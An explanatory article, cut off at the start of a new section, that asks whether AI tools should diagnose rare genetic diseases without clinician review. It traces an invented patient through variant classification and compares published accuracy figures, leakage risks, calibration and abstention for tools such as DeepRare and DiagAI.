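# Should AI diagnose genetic and rare diseases without a clinician's review?

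## How is a genetic diagnosis made, and where could the human be left out?

A genetic diagnosis is a finding that a particular change in a person's DNA causes that person's illness. It matters most in rare disease. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* (Sonner, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports over 8,000 known rare diseases, about 80% of them each caused by changes in a single gene. The count is approximate because definitions of rarity differ and geneticists still disagree about when two similar conditions are really one. The European Union treats a disease as rare if it affects no more than 5 people in 10,000, and United States law does so if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Researchers also report many dozens of new genetic causes every year, according to *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (Duong and Solomon, 2025).

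A clinical geneticist usually makes the diagnosis, working with a laboratory that reads the patient's DNA. Clinical geneticists, called medical geneticists in the United States, are physicians who specialise in diagnosing and managing genetic conditions. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) has come into use in almost every part of this work. Programs compare a child's face with the faces of patients who have known syndromes, pull symptoms out of clinical notes, and rank changes in DNA by how likely each one is to cause disease. In some published tests, they have identified the right disease more often than specialists did.

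Such a program usually provides decision support, also called augmentation, in which it proposes or ranks diagnoses and a clinician or laboratory specialist decides. A process has a human in the loop if a qualified person must review an AI output before it takes effect for a patient. A diagnosis is autonomous if it reaches a patient, or somebody acts on it, without a qualified person having reviewed that case. "Diagnosis" covers a long chain of separate decisions, so whether autonomy should ever be allowed is easier to discuss by following one child through them.

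### From first suspicion to a blood sample

Nora, an invented child, could not sit up at ten months. At two and a half she does not walk and says only four words, and her paediatrician must choose between waiting and referring her to a clinical geneticist. In the traditional route that Duong and Solomon describe, a paediatrician or general practitioner notices the signs, and a geneticist takes over and usually settles the diagnosis with a genetic test. They note that doctors often overlook such patients. Developers have therefore built programs that search electronic health records for people whose pattern of symptoms suggests a genetic condition. Such a program can prompt the referral, but the paediatrician still makes it.

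The geneticist asks about the pregnancy, Nora's growth and her relatives, and then examines her. She finds a distinctive set of facial features, unusually thick body hair and a malformed left hand. These observable features and symptoms make up Nora's phenotype, which the geneticist records using the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary that software can read. She may also upload a photograph of Nora's face to Face2Gene, an app that uses it to suggest syndromes. *AI in variant analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) lists Face2Gene among the tools that can help a doctor judge who needs a genetic test.

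The geneticist then chooses a test. *Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Testing*, a fact sheet from the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), describes the options. A karyotype is an image of whole chromosomes, and a chromosomal microarray finds missing or extra pieces too small to see under a microscope. A targeted panel reads a chosen set of genes. Exome sequencing reads the protein-coding parts of a person's DNA, and genome sequencing reads nearly all of it. For Nora, the geneticist orders genome sequencing with the parents' consent and sends their blood along with hers.

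Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, strongly recommend this "trio" testing because a laboratory looking for a dominant disease can discount most of the variants it also finds in healthy relatives. They also say a laboratory can reasonably refuse to start if the order arrives without clinical information, since it would have nothing to interpret the DNA against.

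### From millions of variants to a shortlist

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference sequence. *Congenital hearing loss* reports three to four million variants per genome, while Sonner and colleagues report up to five million in a healthy person's genome. Software finds them in the sequencing machine's raw output, a step called variant calling. Google's DeepVariant is one of several AI programs that do this. There are too many calls for people to check each one. Instead, laboratory staff choose and validate the software, then use a different method to confirm the few variants they intend to report.

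More software then annotates each variant with how common it is in the population and what it probably does to a protein. AI models such as AlphaMissense and SpliceAI help predict that effect. A filter then removes most of the variants.

The filter deserves more attention than it usually gets. Sonner and colleagues followed 440 patients in Northern Ireland whose genomes were sequenced by Genomics England, a national programme. Clinicians supplied HPO terms, staff used these to select panels of relevant genes, and software sorted the variants into tiers. At first the programme released only the top two tiers to the regional team. For 212 of the 440 patients those tiers were empty, so the team had no variants to interpret and could not make a diagnosis. For the rest, referring clinicians picked at most two variants per patient for formal classification, and the team diagnosed 62 people.

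The programme later released everything, and the team reanalysed the unsolved cases, meaning they re-examined stored sequence data after knowledge or software had improved. They used Exomiser, a program that ranks variants by how well they fit the patient's phenotype. The reanalysis produced 27 more single-gene diagnoses and raised the diagnostic yield, the share of tested patients who receive a confirmed diagnosis, to 20.2%.

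In 23 of the 27 cases that the first pass missed, the gene had not qualified for the panels that staff had applied, mostly because published evidence was still too thin. In two, the filter had discarded the variant because the inheritance looked wrong; one of these patients had a dominant variant from an apparently healthy father, who turned out to carry it in only some of his cells. In the remaining two, the clinician had access to the variant and passed it over. The filter therefore removed the right answer in 25 cases before anyone could consider it. It would be unfair to call that a software failure, since the filter applied rules and gene lists that experts had written, but nobody reviewed its decisions about individual patients at the time.

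Ranking programs such as Exomiser avoid a hard cut-off, but a variant ranked 400th is effectively excluded. The strictest common measure of their performance is top-1 accuracy, the share of test cases in which the program ranks the correct disease or gene first.

### The five classes

Nora's shortlist includes a variant in NIPBL, a gene in which harmful changes cause Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The laboratory must now judge this variant. Nearly all laboratories do this with a scheme that Richards and colleagues wrote for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP). *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories sorted variants into the scheme's five classes.

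| Class | Probability that the variant causes disease | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Above 99% | Diagnosis, prognosis, treatment, testing of relatives |
| Likely pathogenic | Above 90% | The same, together with other evidence of the disease |
| Uncertain significance (VUS) | 10% to 90% | No clinical decision |
| Likely benign | Below 10% | Usually ruled out as the cause |
| Benign | Close to zero | Ruled out as the cause |

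The upper rows follow *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity*, and the numbers are less certain than they look. Richards and colleagues call their 90% cutoff arbitrary. They set it below the 95% a cancer agency had proposed because they believed clinicians and patients would tolerate slightly more error. They also acknowledge that most variants lack the data to support any number.

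To classify a variant, a laboratory scientist collects evidence under 28 criteria, 16 that point towards disease and 12 that point away from it. Each criterion has a weight (supporting, moderate, strong or higher), and rules determine which combinations qualify for each class. If no rule applies, or the evidence conflicts, the variant defaults to uncertain significance.

Nora's variant swaps one building block of the protein for another. It is absent from population databases, which counts as moderate evidence. Several prediction programs agree that the swap does damage. Together they count as one item of supporting evidence, however many the laboratory runs, because they rely on much the same data. One moderate and one supporting item don't meet any classification rule, so the variant is a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Tests then show that neither parent carries it and confirm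 that both are her biological parents. A new variant with confirmed parentage counts as strong evidence, and one strong item plus one moderate item make Nora's variant likely pathogenic.

Many laboratories now reach the same result by adding points. On the usual scale, a supporting item of evidence counts 1 point, a moderate item 2, a strong item 4 and a very strong item 8. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* gives the thresholds as 10 or more for pathogenic, 6 to 9 for likely pathogenic and 0 to 5 for a VUS, with negative totals for the benign classes. Nora's variant goes from 3 points to 7, which moves it from VUS to likely pathogenic.

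A new variant counts as strong evidence only if the child's features fit the gene reasonably well. Richards and colleagues give NIPBL as an example. The argument is strong for a child with the typical face, hair and limb defects, but weaker for a child with nothing more specific than developmental delay, because everyone has about one new variant in the exome by chance. This condition matters for automation because the class of Nora's variant depends partly on whether somebody looked at her hand and recorded what they saw.

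Only some of the criteria are easy to automate. Wilk and colleagues contrast checking whether a variant is absent from population databases, which is a simple lookup, with deciding whether it lies in a "mutational hot spot", which calls for judgement. In *Clinical Impact of Germline Multigene Sequencing in Pediatric Cohorts*, a study of children with tumours, the commercial platform Franklin assigned the criteria that a computer can check, and staff added those that needed family or clinical information. People reviewed every automatic classification and overrode it where the clinical data required.

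The scheme for classifying variants is moving towards a points system. Most of the specialists whom Richards and colleagues consulted at a workshop in November 2013 wanted one, but the working group refused because it thought points implied a precision that the science did not support. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 4.0 will use points. That version is still a draft, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* carries a warning against clinical use. Points and flow diagrams should make classification more consistent between laboratories, and they will also make it easier to automate.

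Automation cannot supply missing evidence, and evidence is often missing. In the ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) find a VUS in roughly a third of multigene panel reports, and more often in patients from ancestries that research has neglected. Of the VUS that laboratories later reclassify, 75% to 95% move towards benign, so a doctor or program that treated a VUS as the probable cause of a patient's disease would usually be wrong. Mighton and colleagues want laboratories to divide VUS into low, mid and high subclasses so that clinicians can focus on the variants most likely to matter.

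### Why a pathogenic variant is not yet a diagnosis

Classifying a variant is separate from diagnosing Nora, because a variant's class is the same whoever carries it. Richards and colleagues insist on this separation and say a laboratory should not call a variant pathogenic in one patient and harmless in the next merely because it doesn't explain the second patient's illness.

Suppose Nora's genome also contains one copy of p.Phe508del, the best-known cystic fibrosis variant, which is undoubtedly pathogenic. Cystic fibrosis is recessive, so a child needs two faulty copies of the gene to have it. Nora is therefore only a carrier, like about 3.6% of people of European descent, and her delay has some other cause. A program could classify the variant correctly and still badly mislead her parents by presenting it as the explanation. Other variants cause disease in only some of the people who carry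 them, or cause a second disease that the patient has, but not the one that brought her to the clinic.

The laboratory's report lists each variant with its gene, disease, inheritance and class, sets out the evidence, and states whether the finding explains the reason for the test fully, partly or not at all. Richards and colleagues advise laboratories to leave out the raw scores of prediction programs, since doctors who do not know the programs' limits will probably misread the scores. A laboratory specialist, in the ACMG's view a board-certified molecular geneticist or the equivalent, interprets the results and is responsible for the report. According to Wilk and colleagues, AI products such as AI-MARRVEL, Emedgene and Franklin already automate many of the steps from annotated variants to a ranked and classified result.

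The report goes back to the geneticist, who compares it with the child. A likely pathogenic variant needs to be supported by other evidence of the disease. Nora's hand, hair and face provide that evidence, so the geneticist diagnoses Cornelia de Lange syndrome. (In Northern Ireland, a team of scientists and clinicians had to agree on the classification of each variant before a positive report went out.) The geneticist or a genetic counsellor then tells the parents. Genetic counsellors are health professionals, usually not physicians, who are trained to explain genetic risk, tests and results to families. Chatbots already answer some patients' questions about testing. ASHG, a professional society, is confident that geneticists and counsellors will "always have the last word", but its fact sheet offers no evidence for this expectation.

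Testing relatives comes last, and it has two purposes. The first is to classify the variant. The laboratory tested Nora's parents for this reason, and Mighton and colleagues recommend the same for a VUS if the result could change its class. The second is to learn about the relative's own health, and *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* rules out testing for this purpose when the variant is a VUS. Nora's parents do not carry her variant in their blood. Somebody also has to explain that they are unlikely to have another affected child but still could, because a parent can carry a variant in egg or sperm cells alone.

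### How long it takes

Nora's parents began to worry when she was ten months old. The paediatrician referred her at 30 months, the clinic took blood at 36 months, and the report came 12 weeks later. Her diagnosis took 29 months from her parents' first worry, nine from the referral, or three from the blood sample. Published averages differ because they are also measured from different starting points.

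Wilk and colleagues give an average time to diagnosis of 4 to 19 years across high-income countries. They take the range from earlier publications, including a survey that asked patients to look back, and do not define the starting point. Sonner and colleagues report a median of 778 days from enrolment in the sequencing project to the diagnostic report. That leaves out the years before enrolment, when many of these patients had already had other gene tests. NHS England's 12-week standard for such sequencing covers only the return of a result, which may well be "no diagnosis found". Average times to diagnosis also tend to leave out people who are still waiting for one.

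A program that interprets a genome in minutes would shorten the last three of Nora's 29 months. A program that prompted her paediatrician to consider a genetic cause a year earlier would save far more time without diagnosing anything.

### Four places for the human

AI and people can share any of these decisions in four ways.

1. AI suggests and a person decides. Exomiser ranks candidates for Nora, and the geneticist picks one or none.
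2. AI decides and a person approves each case. A program classifies the variant and drafts the report, which cannot leave the laboratory until a specialist has signed it.
3. AI decides and a person audits samples or exceptions. The program issues most reports itself, and specialists see the ones it flags, or a random few afterwards.
4. AI decides alone. Nora's parents receive the name of a syndrome, and no specialist sees her file before or after.

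Suggestion and case-by-case approval both keep a human in the loop, but approval leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have grounds to doubt it. A geneticist given a list of candidates has to form a view, whereas one given a finished report only has to find no fault in it.

Calling a system "supervised" is misleading when people only audit it. If a laboratory checks one report in fifty, the other 49 families still receive an autonomous diagnosis. If specialists see only the exceptional cases, the arrangement depends on whether the program can identify them. This ability is called abstention, meaning that the program withholds a diagnosis when its evidence is too weak.

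Duong and Solomon expect clinical genome sequencing to reach this stage within about two to five years of their article, between 2027 and 2030. They base this on non-invasive prenatal testing, a blood test in pregnancy that looks for chromosome disorders in the fetus. Laboratories release the vast majority of those results with minimal individual oversight and pull out a few for human review. Solomon knows the economics first-hand as a former managing director at GeneDx, a testing company, though he and Duong call their predictions deliberately provocative. The comparison is imperfect because the prenatal test is a screen, and doctors confirm a positive result with a further test before they treat it as a diagnosis. Nora's report would have no confirming test unless somebody ordered one.

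A laboratory can automate one step of a genetic diagnosis and still have people review the result. Variant calling already runs without human involvement, as did the first filter in Northern Ireland, but scientists and clinicians reviewed every positive report. Their review protected patients against a wrong variant on the shortlist, but it could not recover a right variant that the filter had removed, because a reviewer at the final step sees only the variants that earlier steps kept.

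Conversely, a diagnosis is sometimes autonomous even though people are involved at every stage. A doctor can order the test, a technician can load the sample and a nurse can hand over the printout without anyone qualified to judge the result having looked at it.

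## How accurate are the tools when they work alone?

How much a clinician's review matters depends on how often the tool is wrong. Developers usually report top-1 accuracy, which is how often the tool's first-ranked answer is correct. Published scores for the leading systems range from about 20% to over 70%. Much of that spread comes from which patients the developers chose and how much information they gave the software.

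### From Nora's notes to a ranked list

The best-known recent system is DeepRare, which a team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in February 2026. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text that can read a question and write an answer. DeepRare is "agentic", meaning the model can call other programs, read their results and choose the next step before it answers. It has 40 of these specialised tools, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*.

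Suppose Nora's geneticist gives DeepRare the case. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which compares DeepRare with a rival design, the geneticist can enter free text, HPO terms or the file of variants from the sequencing laboratory. If she pastes in her clinic letter, the software must first turn it into standard terms. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, regard this as a weak point because DeepRare depends on those terms being accurate. If the letter describes Nora's hand loosely and the software records the wrong malformation, every later search will be based on a malformation Nora does not have.

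The language model then passes the terms to its search tools. Some search medical databases for diseases with these features, and another searches solved cases for patients who resemble Nora. If the geneticist has supplied the variant file, a separate module searches it for changes that could explain the same features. The model weighs the results and writes a ranked list of diseases, with reasons and references for each. Nora's list would ideally have Cornelia de Lange syndrome at the top, with her NIPBL variant and articles on the typical face and limbs beside it. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) praises the design because it needs little training of its own and can take in new gene discoveries as they appear.

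Ten rare-disease specialists checked DeepRare's references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports that their average score for reference accuracy was 95.4%. That is reassuring because this type of software sometimes invents sources, but a list can cite real, relevant articles for every disease and still rank the wrong disease first. DeepRare's first choice is wrong far more than 5% of the time, so many of its wrong answers must come with good references. A geneticist can follow those references and find the mistake, but they would mainly make it more convincing to parents reading the list alone.

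### DeepRare's scores

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles DeepRare's results with those of 14 other studies. Using only HPO terms, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of 5,426 cases from seven public test sets. DeepSeek-V3, the language model inside it, ranked it first in about 26% without the tools. With exome data, DeepRare reached 69.1%. That increase is probably a poor measure of how much DNA data improves accuracy, because the lower figure is an average over public sets and the higher one must come from patients who had exomes.

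DeepRare's accuracy also varied widely around the average. It scored 73% on RAMEDIS, a set of 624 cases covering 74 diseases, with about eight cases per disease, but 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, which covers 355 diseases. A hospital would need to know which set its patients resemble before it could estimate how well DeepRare would perform there.

DeepRare's comparison with clinicians attracted the most attention. LabMedica reports that it outperformed experienced clinicians, and press accounts say it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the specialists. Other developers make similar claims. Yang and colleagues report that their own model, RareSeek-R1, performed as well as experienced physicians. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*, claim an improvement over physicians of 12% to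 60% for their system, Hygieia, although one of their hospital test sets included only five patients.

These comparisons are good evidence that software can match a specialist at naming a disease from a written summary, but that is a small part of a specialist's work. When the case is already closed, the specialist cannot look at the child's hand again, ask about a cousin or order another test, as a geneticist normally would if the summary left her unsure. The specialists themselves were wrong in almost half the cases, according to the press figures, so neither a person nor a program should send a family a first guess from a summary.

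### Why scores vary so much

Off-the-shelf language models do worse than systems with extra help, such as database searches or further training on rare diseases. In a meta-analysis, Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from earlier studies, covering 39,529 cases. Off-the-shelf models ranked the right disease first in 35.4% of cases, while systems with extra help averaged 52.5%.

The choice of test set affected scores more than the design of the system did. Across two public collections of cases, the average score was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Just over half the diseases in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% in RareBench. An off-the-shelf model scored 64.5% on 152 Chinese cases in which fewer than 2% of the diseases were that rare. The tools therefore tend to do best on the diseases that a specialist is most likely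 to have seen. However, some test sets with similar shares of very rare diseases gave quite different scores.

Diseases missing from a system's training can be even harder for it to diagnose. MINT, a model with extra training on rare-disease cases, scored 47.6% on diseases that had appeared in its training and 7.0% on diseases that had not. Because researchers keep finding new genetic causes, such a system starts to go out of date as soon as its training ends.

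The tools' accuracy depends as much on their input as on the disease. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues concluded in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2025) that language models still did worse than older software built for rare diseases. Yang and colleagues, however, found that the language model RareSeek-R1 was far more accurate than Exomiser, the ranking program that the team in Northern Ireland used. Differences in input help reconcile the two findings. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in only 5.7% of cases when other software extracted the HPO terms from hospital records. On RareBench, where people had prepared the terms, it did so in 23.2% of cases, and its top ten contained the right disease as often as RareSeek-R1's did. Exomiser works well if an expert has examined the patient and chosen the terms, so its accuracy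 in those tests is partly due to the expert's work.

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, later built their own system, liteOdyssey, and its results show how far a score can fall on real patients. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) describes how they started with a written procedure that an ordinary language model could follow. The model must form an impression from the most specific features, list candidate genes, and gather the evidence for and against each disease. If something remains unexplained, it must search again, and before it finishes it must compare the leading disease with rarer ones that might fit better. The team improved the procedure on 50 practice cases. After each round, a second model looked for where the reasoning had gone wrong and proposed a change. Clinicians accepted a change only if it was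 medically sound and did not worsen the results on the practice cases.

On 1,243 public cases covering 722 diseases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first in 59.3%, using only the patients' symptoms and no DNA. The same model without the procedure or its tools did so in 26.5%. The improvement was almost identical on the 679 diseases that had not appeared in the practice cases, so the procedure did more than list answers from those cases.

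The team then tried liteOdyssey on 515 patients who had eventually been diagnosed by the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors have been unable to find a diagnosis. Even after the team had adapted the procedure using 50 of these cases, its first diagnosis was correct in 20.4%, against 16.7% for the model alone. That is an improvement of less than four percentage points, compared with 33 on public cases.

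Nguyen and colleagues attribute liteOdyssey's lower accuracy in the network to its more complex patients, which must be a large part of the reason. Another may be leakage, which happens when software has already seen the answers to a test or can look them up. Public cases often come from published articles, which language models learn from, whereas the network's records are private. liteOdyssey can also search PubMed, an index of medical literature, while it works, so it could find the report that first described a patient unless the search excludes it. In the earlier meta-analysis, the reviewers judged leakage a serious risk in 18 of the 19 results, including DeepRare's.

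DeepRare can draw on a store of 67,795 solved cases. On LIRICAL, a set of 370 cases taken from the literature, it scored 39.5% without the store and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Looking up similar patients is a sensible way to diagnose, and human specialists do it too, but it helps least when the patient's disease has hardly been described.

In these tests, there is little sign so far that newer language models solve the problem by themselves. More than half of the pooled results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whereas liteOdyssey ran on the much newer GPT-5.4. Without liteOdyssey's procedure and tools, GPT-5.4 scored 35.1% on LIRICAL, within the range of 25.7% to 38.1% that earlier models scored on the same set. The scoring methods may differ slightly, but a large improvement would still have shown. Most of the progress has come from giving the models better sources and a better procedure.

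### Ranking variants and recognising faces

DiagAI, a commercial system from the French company SeqOne Genomics, starts from the patient's DNA. It gives each variant one score for how damaging it is likely to be and another for how well its gene matches the patient's HPO terms. It then adjusts the result for inheritance and sequencing quality. Variants that score highly enough go on a shortlist.

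In *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization*, Ruzicka, Ravel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for SeqOne, tested DiagAI on exomes from 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease. Geneticists had already found the cause in 196 of them. DiagAI ranked the causal variant first in 74% of these 196 when it had the patient's symptoms, recorded as HPO terms, and in 42% when it did not. The DNA was the same both times, so almost half of its successes depended on someone having recorded the symptoms.

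The shortlist did better than the first choice. It typically held about a dozen variants when HPO terms were available, and it included the causal one in 94.9% of the solved cases. A laboratory scientist could read a list of that length quickly, as SeqOne intended. Ruzicka and colleagues say that DiagAI automatically detects fewer than 60% of diagnosed cases and that the path to full automation is long.

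The ten cases in which the shortlist missed the answer involved nine variants, because two patients had the same one. DiagAI learned to recognize harmful variants from ClinVar, a public archive in which laboratories record their classifications. ClinVar listed four of the nine variants as benign and two as uncertain. It had also listed a seventh, in the gene COL4A4, as benign when SeqOne assembled the training data, but has since changed it to pathogenic. DiagAI had therefore learned the archive's mistakes. DiagAI scored one of the remaining two variants correctly, but a quality filter then removed it.

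Facial analysis has a longer history. Face2Gene uses DeepGestalt, an algorithm its developers described in 2019. Solomon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine*, cites that work as evidence that AI can equal or outperform most genetics experts at identifying conditions from facial images. Such a tool is useful for Nora because Cornelia de Lange syndrome causes recognisable facial features. It is much less useful for a patient whose disease affects only the kidneys. Its accuracy on images of known syndromes also does not show how well it would perform on a child who has none of them.

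Researchers soon began to use the face as one kind of evidence among several. *PEDIA*, a 2019 study, combined DeepGestalt's scores with scores for the patient's variants to rank genes. This is closer to what a geneticist does. Nora's face makes her NIPBL variant more convincing, and the variant makes it less likely that the resemblance is a coincidence.

### Deciding whether a variant is harmful

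Ranking the right variant first is easier than deciding whether it causes disease, because some variant has to come first even when every candidate is weak. In *Discordance between a deep learning model and clinical-grade variant pathogenicity classification*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the harder task in a group of patients with rare diseases. They reported disagreement between a deep-learning model and the classifications that laboratories use for patient care. Solomon, who expects AI to replace many geneticists, still cites their study when he lists tasks at which AI will make mistakes.

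*Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* separates variants that AlphaMissense classifies as harmful and ClinVar as benign from those for which the reverse is true. If the software wrongly classifies a variant as harmful and nobody reviews the result, a family receives a false diagnosis. If it wrongly classifies one as benign, the correct diagnosis is missed, as happened to 25 patients in Northern Ireland. Ruzicka and colleagues found that AlphaMissense made this second error on 7 of 62 variants that geneticists had confirmed as causes of kidney disease. The sample was small, and they were comparing AlphaMissense with their own company's product, but an error rate of about 11% would be far too high for a program used without review.

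One source of error is the programs' training data. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (2025) found that programs trained on curated databases often reproduce an imbalance between genes in those databases. If almost every recorded variant in a gene is harmful, a program can score well by classifying every variant in that gene as harmful, but it will then be wrong about a patient who carries a harmless one. The ACMG/AMP scheme limits the effect of such errors by giving these predictors little weight, and they supplied only one of the seven points for Nora's variant.

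Complete classification platforms apply many of the scheme's criteria automatically, and their classifications also differ from experts'. *Evaluating seven bioinformatics platforms for tertiary analysis of genomic data* tested seven commercial platforms on 24 variants. Franklin matched the reference classification exactly for 18 of them, SeqOne's platform for 12 and CentoCloud for 10. Many of the mismatches would have made no difference to a patient, but two of Franklin's and nine of CentoCloud's would have. In eight of those nine, CentoCloud left the variant as uncertain. Leaving a harmful variant as uncertain is usually a safer mistake than calling a harmless one pathogenic, but it still leaves the patient without a diagnosis.

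### What tests on solved cases leave out

Nearly all these scores come from retrospective tests, in which researchers run the software on old cases whose answers they know. *aiDIVA*, a paper on another diagnostic system, is a typical example. In all 3,041 of its test cases, experts had already found a causal variant in a single gene. The developers excluded patients whose disease came from a missing, extra or rearranged stretch of DNA. This is a reasonable way to compare two ranking programs, but it cannot show what either program does when there is no causal variant to find.

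DiagAI's 74% applies only to the 196 kidney patients whose geneticists had found a cause. The other 770 were tested for the same reason but received no diagnosis. If a laboratory had treated DiagAI's top-ranked variant as the diagnosis for all 966 patients, about 145 of them (15%) would have received the answer their geneticists reached. Some of the 770 may have had a genetic cause that the geneticists missed, and AI can be used to re-examine such cases, but nobody could have told from the top-ranked variant alone which patients those were.

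Old records also contain hindsight. When Yang and colleagues gave RareSeek-R1 complete hospital records, it ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases, and it did slightly better on records from other hospitals. Given only the symptoms that software had extracted from the same records, it scored 19.2%. They attribute the difference to information that HPO terms do not capture, such as earlier genetic findings, scans and the response to treatment. Much of this is real evidence that any doctor would want. However, all these patients had a definite diagnosis by the time the developers collected their records, and doctors choose scans and treatments partly based on what they already suspect. Nora's record at 30 months contains little beyond a paediatrician's concern, so the score on complete records is a poor guide to how the model would do with hers.

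Most tests also assume that the patient has a rare disease. A two-year-old who says only four words may have a genetic syndrome, or she may have poor hearing after repeated ear infections. Liu and colleagues report that even advanced models cannot reliably distinguish common from rare diseases, and that the same model can give different answers when run twice on the same case. Hygieia therefore first estimates whether the disease is common or rare and uses a different procedure for each, instead of looking for a rare disease in every patient. In their tests, this worked much better than asking a language model directly.

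### A thousand referrals

A hypothetical clinic shows how much these omissions matter. Of its 1,000 referred patients, 300 have a disease with a genetic cause that current methods can find. The other 700 have a disease with either a non-genetic cause or a genetic one that nobody can yet identify. The clinic uses a tool that always names a disease and has a top-1 accuracy of 70%.

The tool names the right disease for 210 of the 300 people and the wrong one for the other 90. It also names a disease for each of the 700, and all of those answers are wrong. In total, 210 diagnoses are correct and 790 are wrong. The developers could truthfully advertise 70% accuracy, but a diagnosis from this clinic would have a 21% chance of being correct.

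If a tool can decline to answer when its confidence is low, it gives far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Suppose the tool attaches a confidence score to each answer and withholds those below a chosen threshold. At a moderate threshold, it still gives 180 of its 210 correct answers. It also gives 20 of the 90 wrong answers among patients with a findable cause, and 50 of the 700 among everyone else. At a strict threshold, it gives 120 correct answers, 3 wrong answers among patients with a findable cause, and 5 among everyone else.

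| Setting | Diagnoses issued | Right | Wrong | Share right in the clinic | Share right if tested only on the 300 | Findable causes left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1,000 | 210 | 790 | 21% | 70% | 0 |
| Moderate threshold | 250 | 180 | 70 | 72% | 90% | 100 |
| Strict threshold | 128 | 120 | 8 | 94% | 98% | 177 |

The strict setting removes 782 of the 790 wrong diagnoses by leaving 872 people without an answer. A specialist might have found the disease in 177 of them, so the clinic still needs specialists. With the moderate setting, 90% of answers are right in a test on solved cases, but only 72% are right in the clinic, because most of the wrong answers go to people the test left out.

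Confidence scores therefore need to be calibrated to match how often the tool is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration holds only for patients like those the developers measured it on. Suppose a paediatric service uses the strict setting for 1,000 children, of whom only 30 have a findable genetic cause. If the tool behaves exactly as before, it will issue about 12 correct diagnoses and 7 wrong ones, and the share of right answers will drop from 94% to about 62%.

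Developers have begun to build systems that can decline to give a diagnosis. Hygieia takes the majority answer from several outputs and uses the level of agreement as its measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues found that higher-confidence answers were more often right. Low agreement is a useful warning sign, but high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can misinterpret a symptom the same way every time.

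*Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Predictor Concordance* describes a more cautious method for one gene, LDLR, in which harmful variants cause inherited high cholesterol. The software sorted 1,092 variants of uncertain significance. It marked 69% as leaning towards harmful or benign and left 31% unresolved, either because the prediction programs gave conflicting results or because the evidence favoured neither label. The labels were only suggestions about which variants a person should examine first.

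### What a tool must show before its answers can stand unreviewed

An autonomous tool should be judged by the share of its diagnoses that are correct among everyone who would really be sent to it. A high top-1 score on solved cases is not enough, even if the tool outperforms specialists on those cases. Measuring that share requires a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients before anyone knows the diagnosis. They would have to take every referral in turn, including children with common illnesses and those for whom no cause is ever found. The tool should work from doctors' ordinary notes, because an expert who tidies up the HPO terms beforehand is doing part of the tool's work. The developers should fix the threshold in advance, and specialists who cannot see the tool's answer should establish the diagnosis.

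The thresholds for classifying variants, 90% certainty for likely pathogenic and 99% for pathogenic, suggest how certain an unreviewed diagnosis should be. The 90% threshold relies on a doctor looking for other evidence of the disease, which wouldn't happen without a reviewer. The 99% threshold therefore seems more suitable, and the strict setting in the invented clinic, at 94%, would not meet it.

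Showing that a tool is 99% accurate takes many patients. If it issues 300 diagnoses in a row without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no higher than about 1%. At the strict setting, the clinic would need more than 2,300 referrals to produce 300 diagnoses, and a single error would raise the number needed. The study would also need enough patients with very rare diseases to show whether the tool abstains in those cases, because a tool with high average accuracy could still be wrong for most patients in one group.

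None of the 15 studies in the meta-analysis came close to this. All were retrospective, no outside group had repeated any of them, and the reviewers rated every result at high risk of bias. liteOdyssey's developers also tested it on past cases, and they call for prospective studies.

If a tool passed such a study, the result would apply only to the version tested. DeepRare's databases can change as knowledge grows, which is part of its appeal, and its developers can replace the language model at its centre. Either change could alter which answers rise above the threshold, so somebody would have to repeat at least part of the test before the new version issued diagnoses on its own.

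## Does a clinician's review make the result better or worse?

No one has yet shown that an AI tool's diagnoses are reliable enough to use without review, so the usual safeguard is to have a clinician check them. This assumes that the reviewer will catch more errors than they introduce. A reviewer can stop a wrong diagnosis but can also reject a correct one, and if they reject too many correct ones, patients would be better off with the unreviewed diagnosis.

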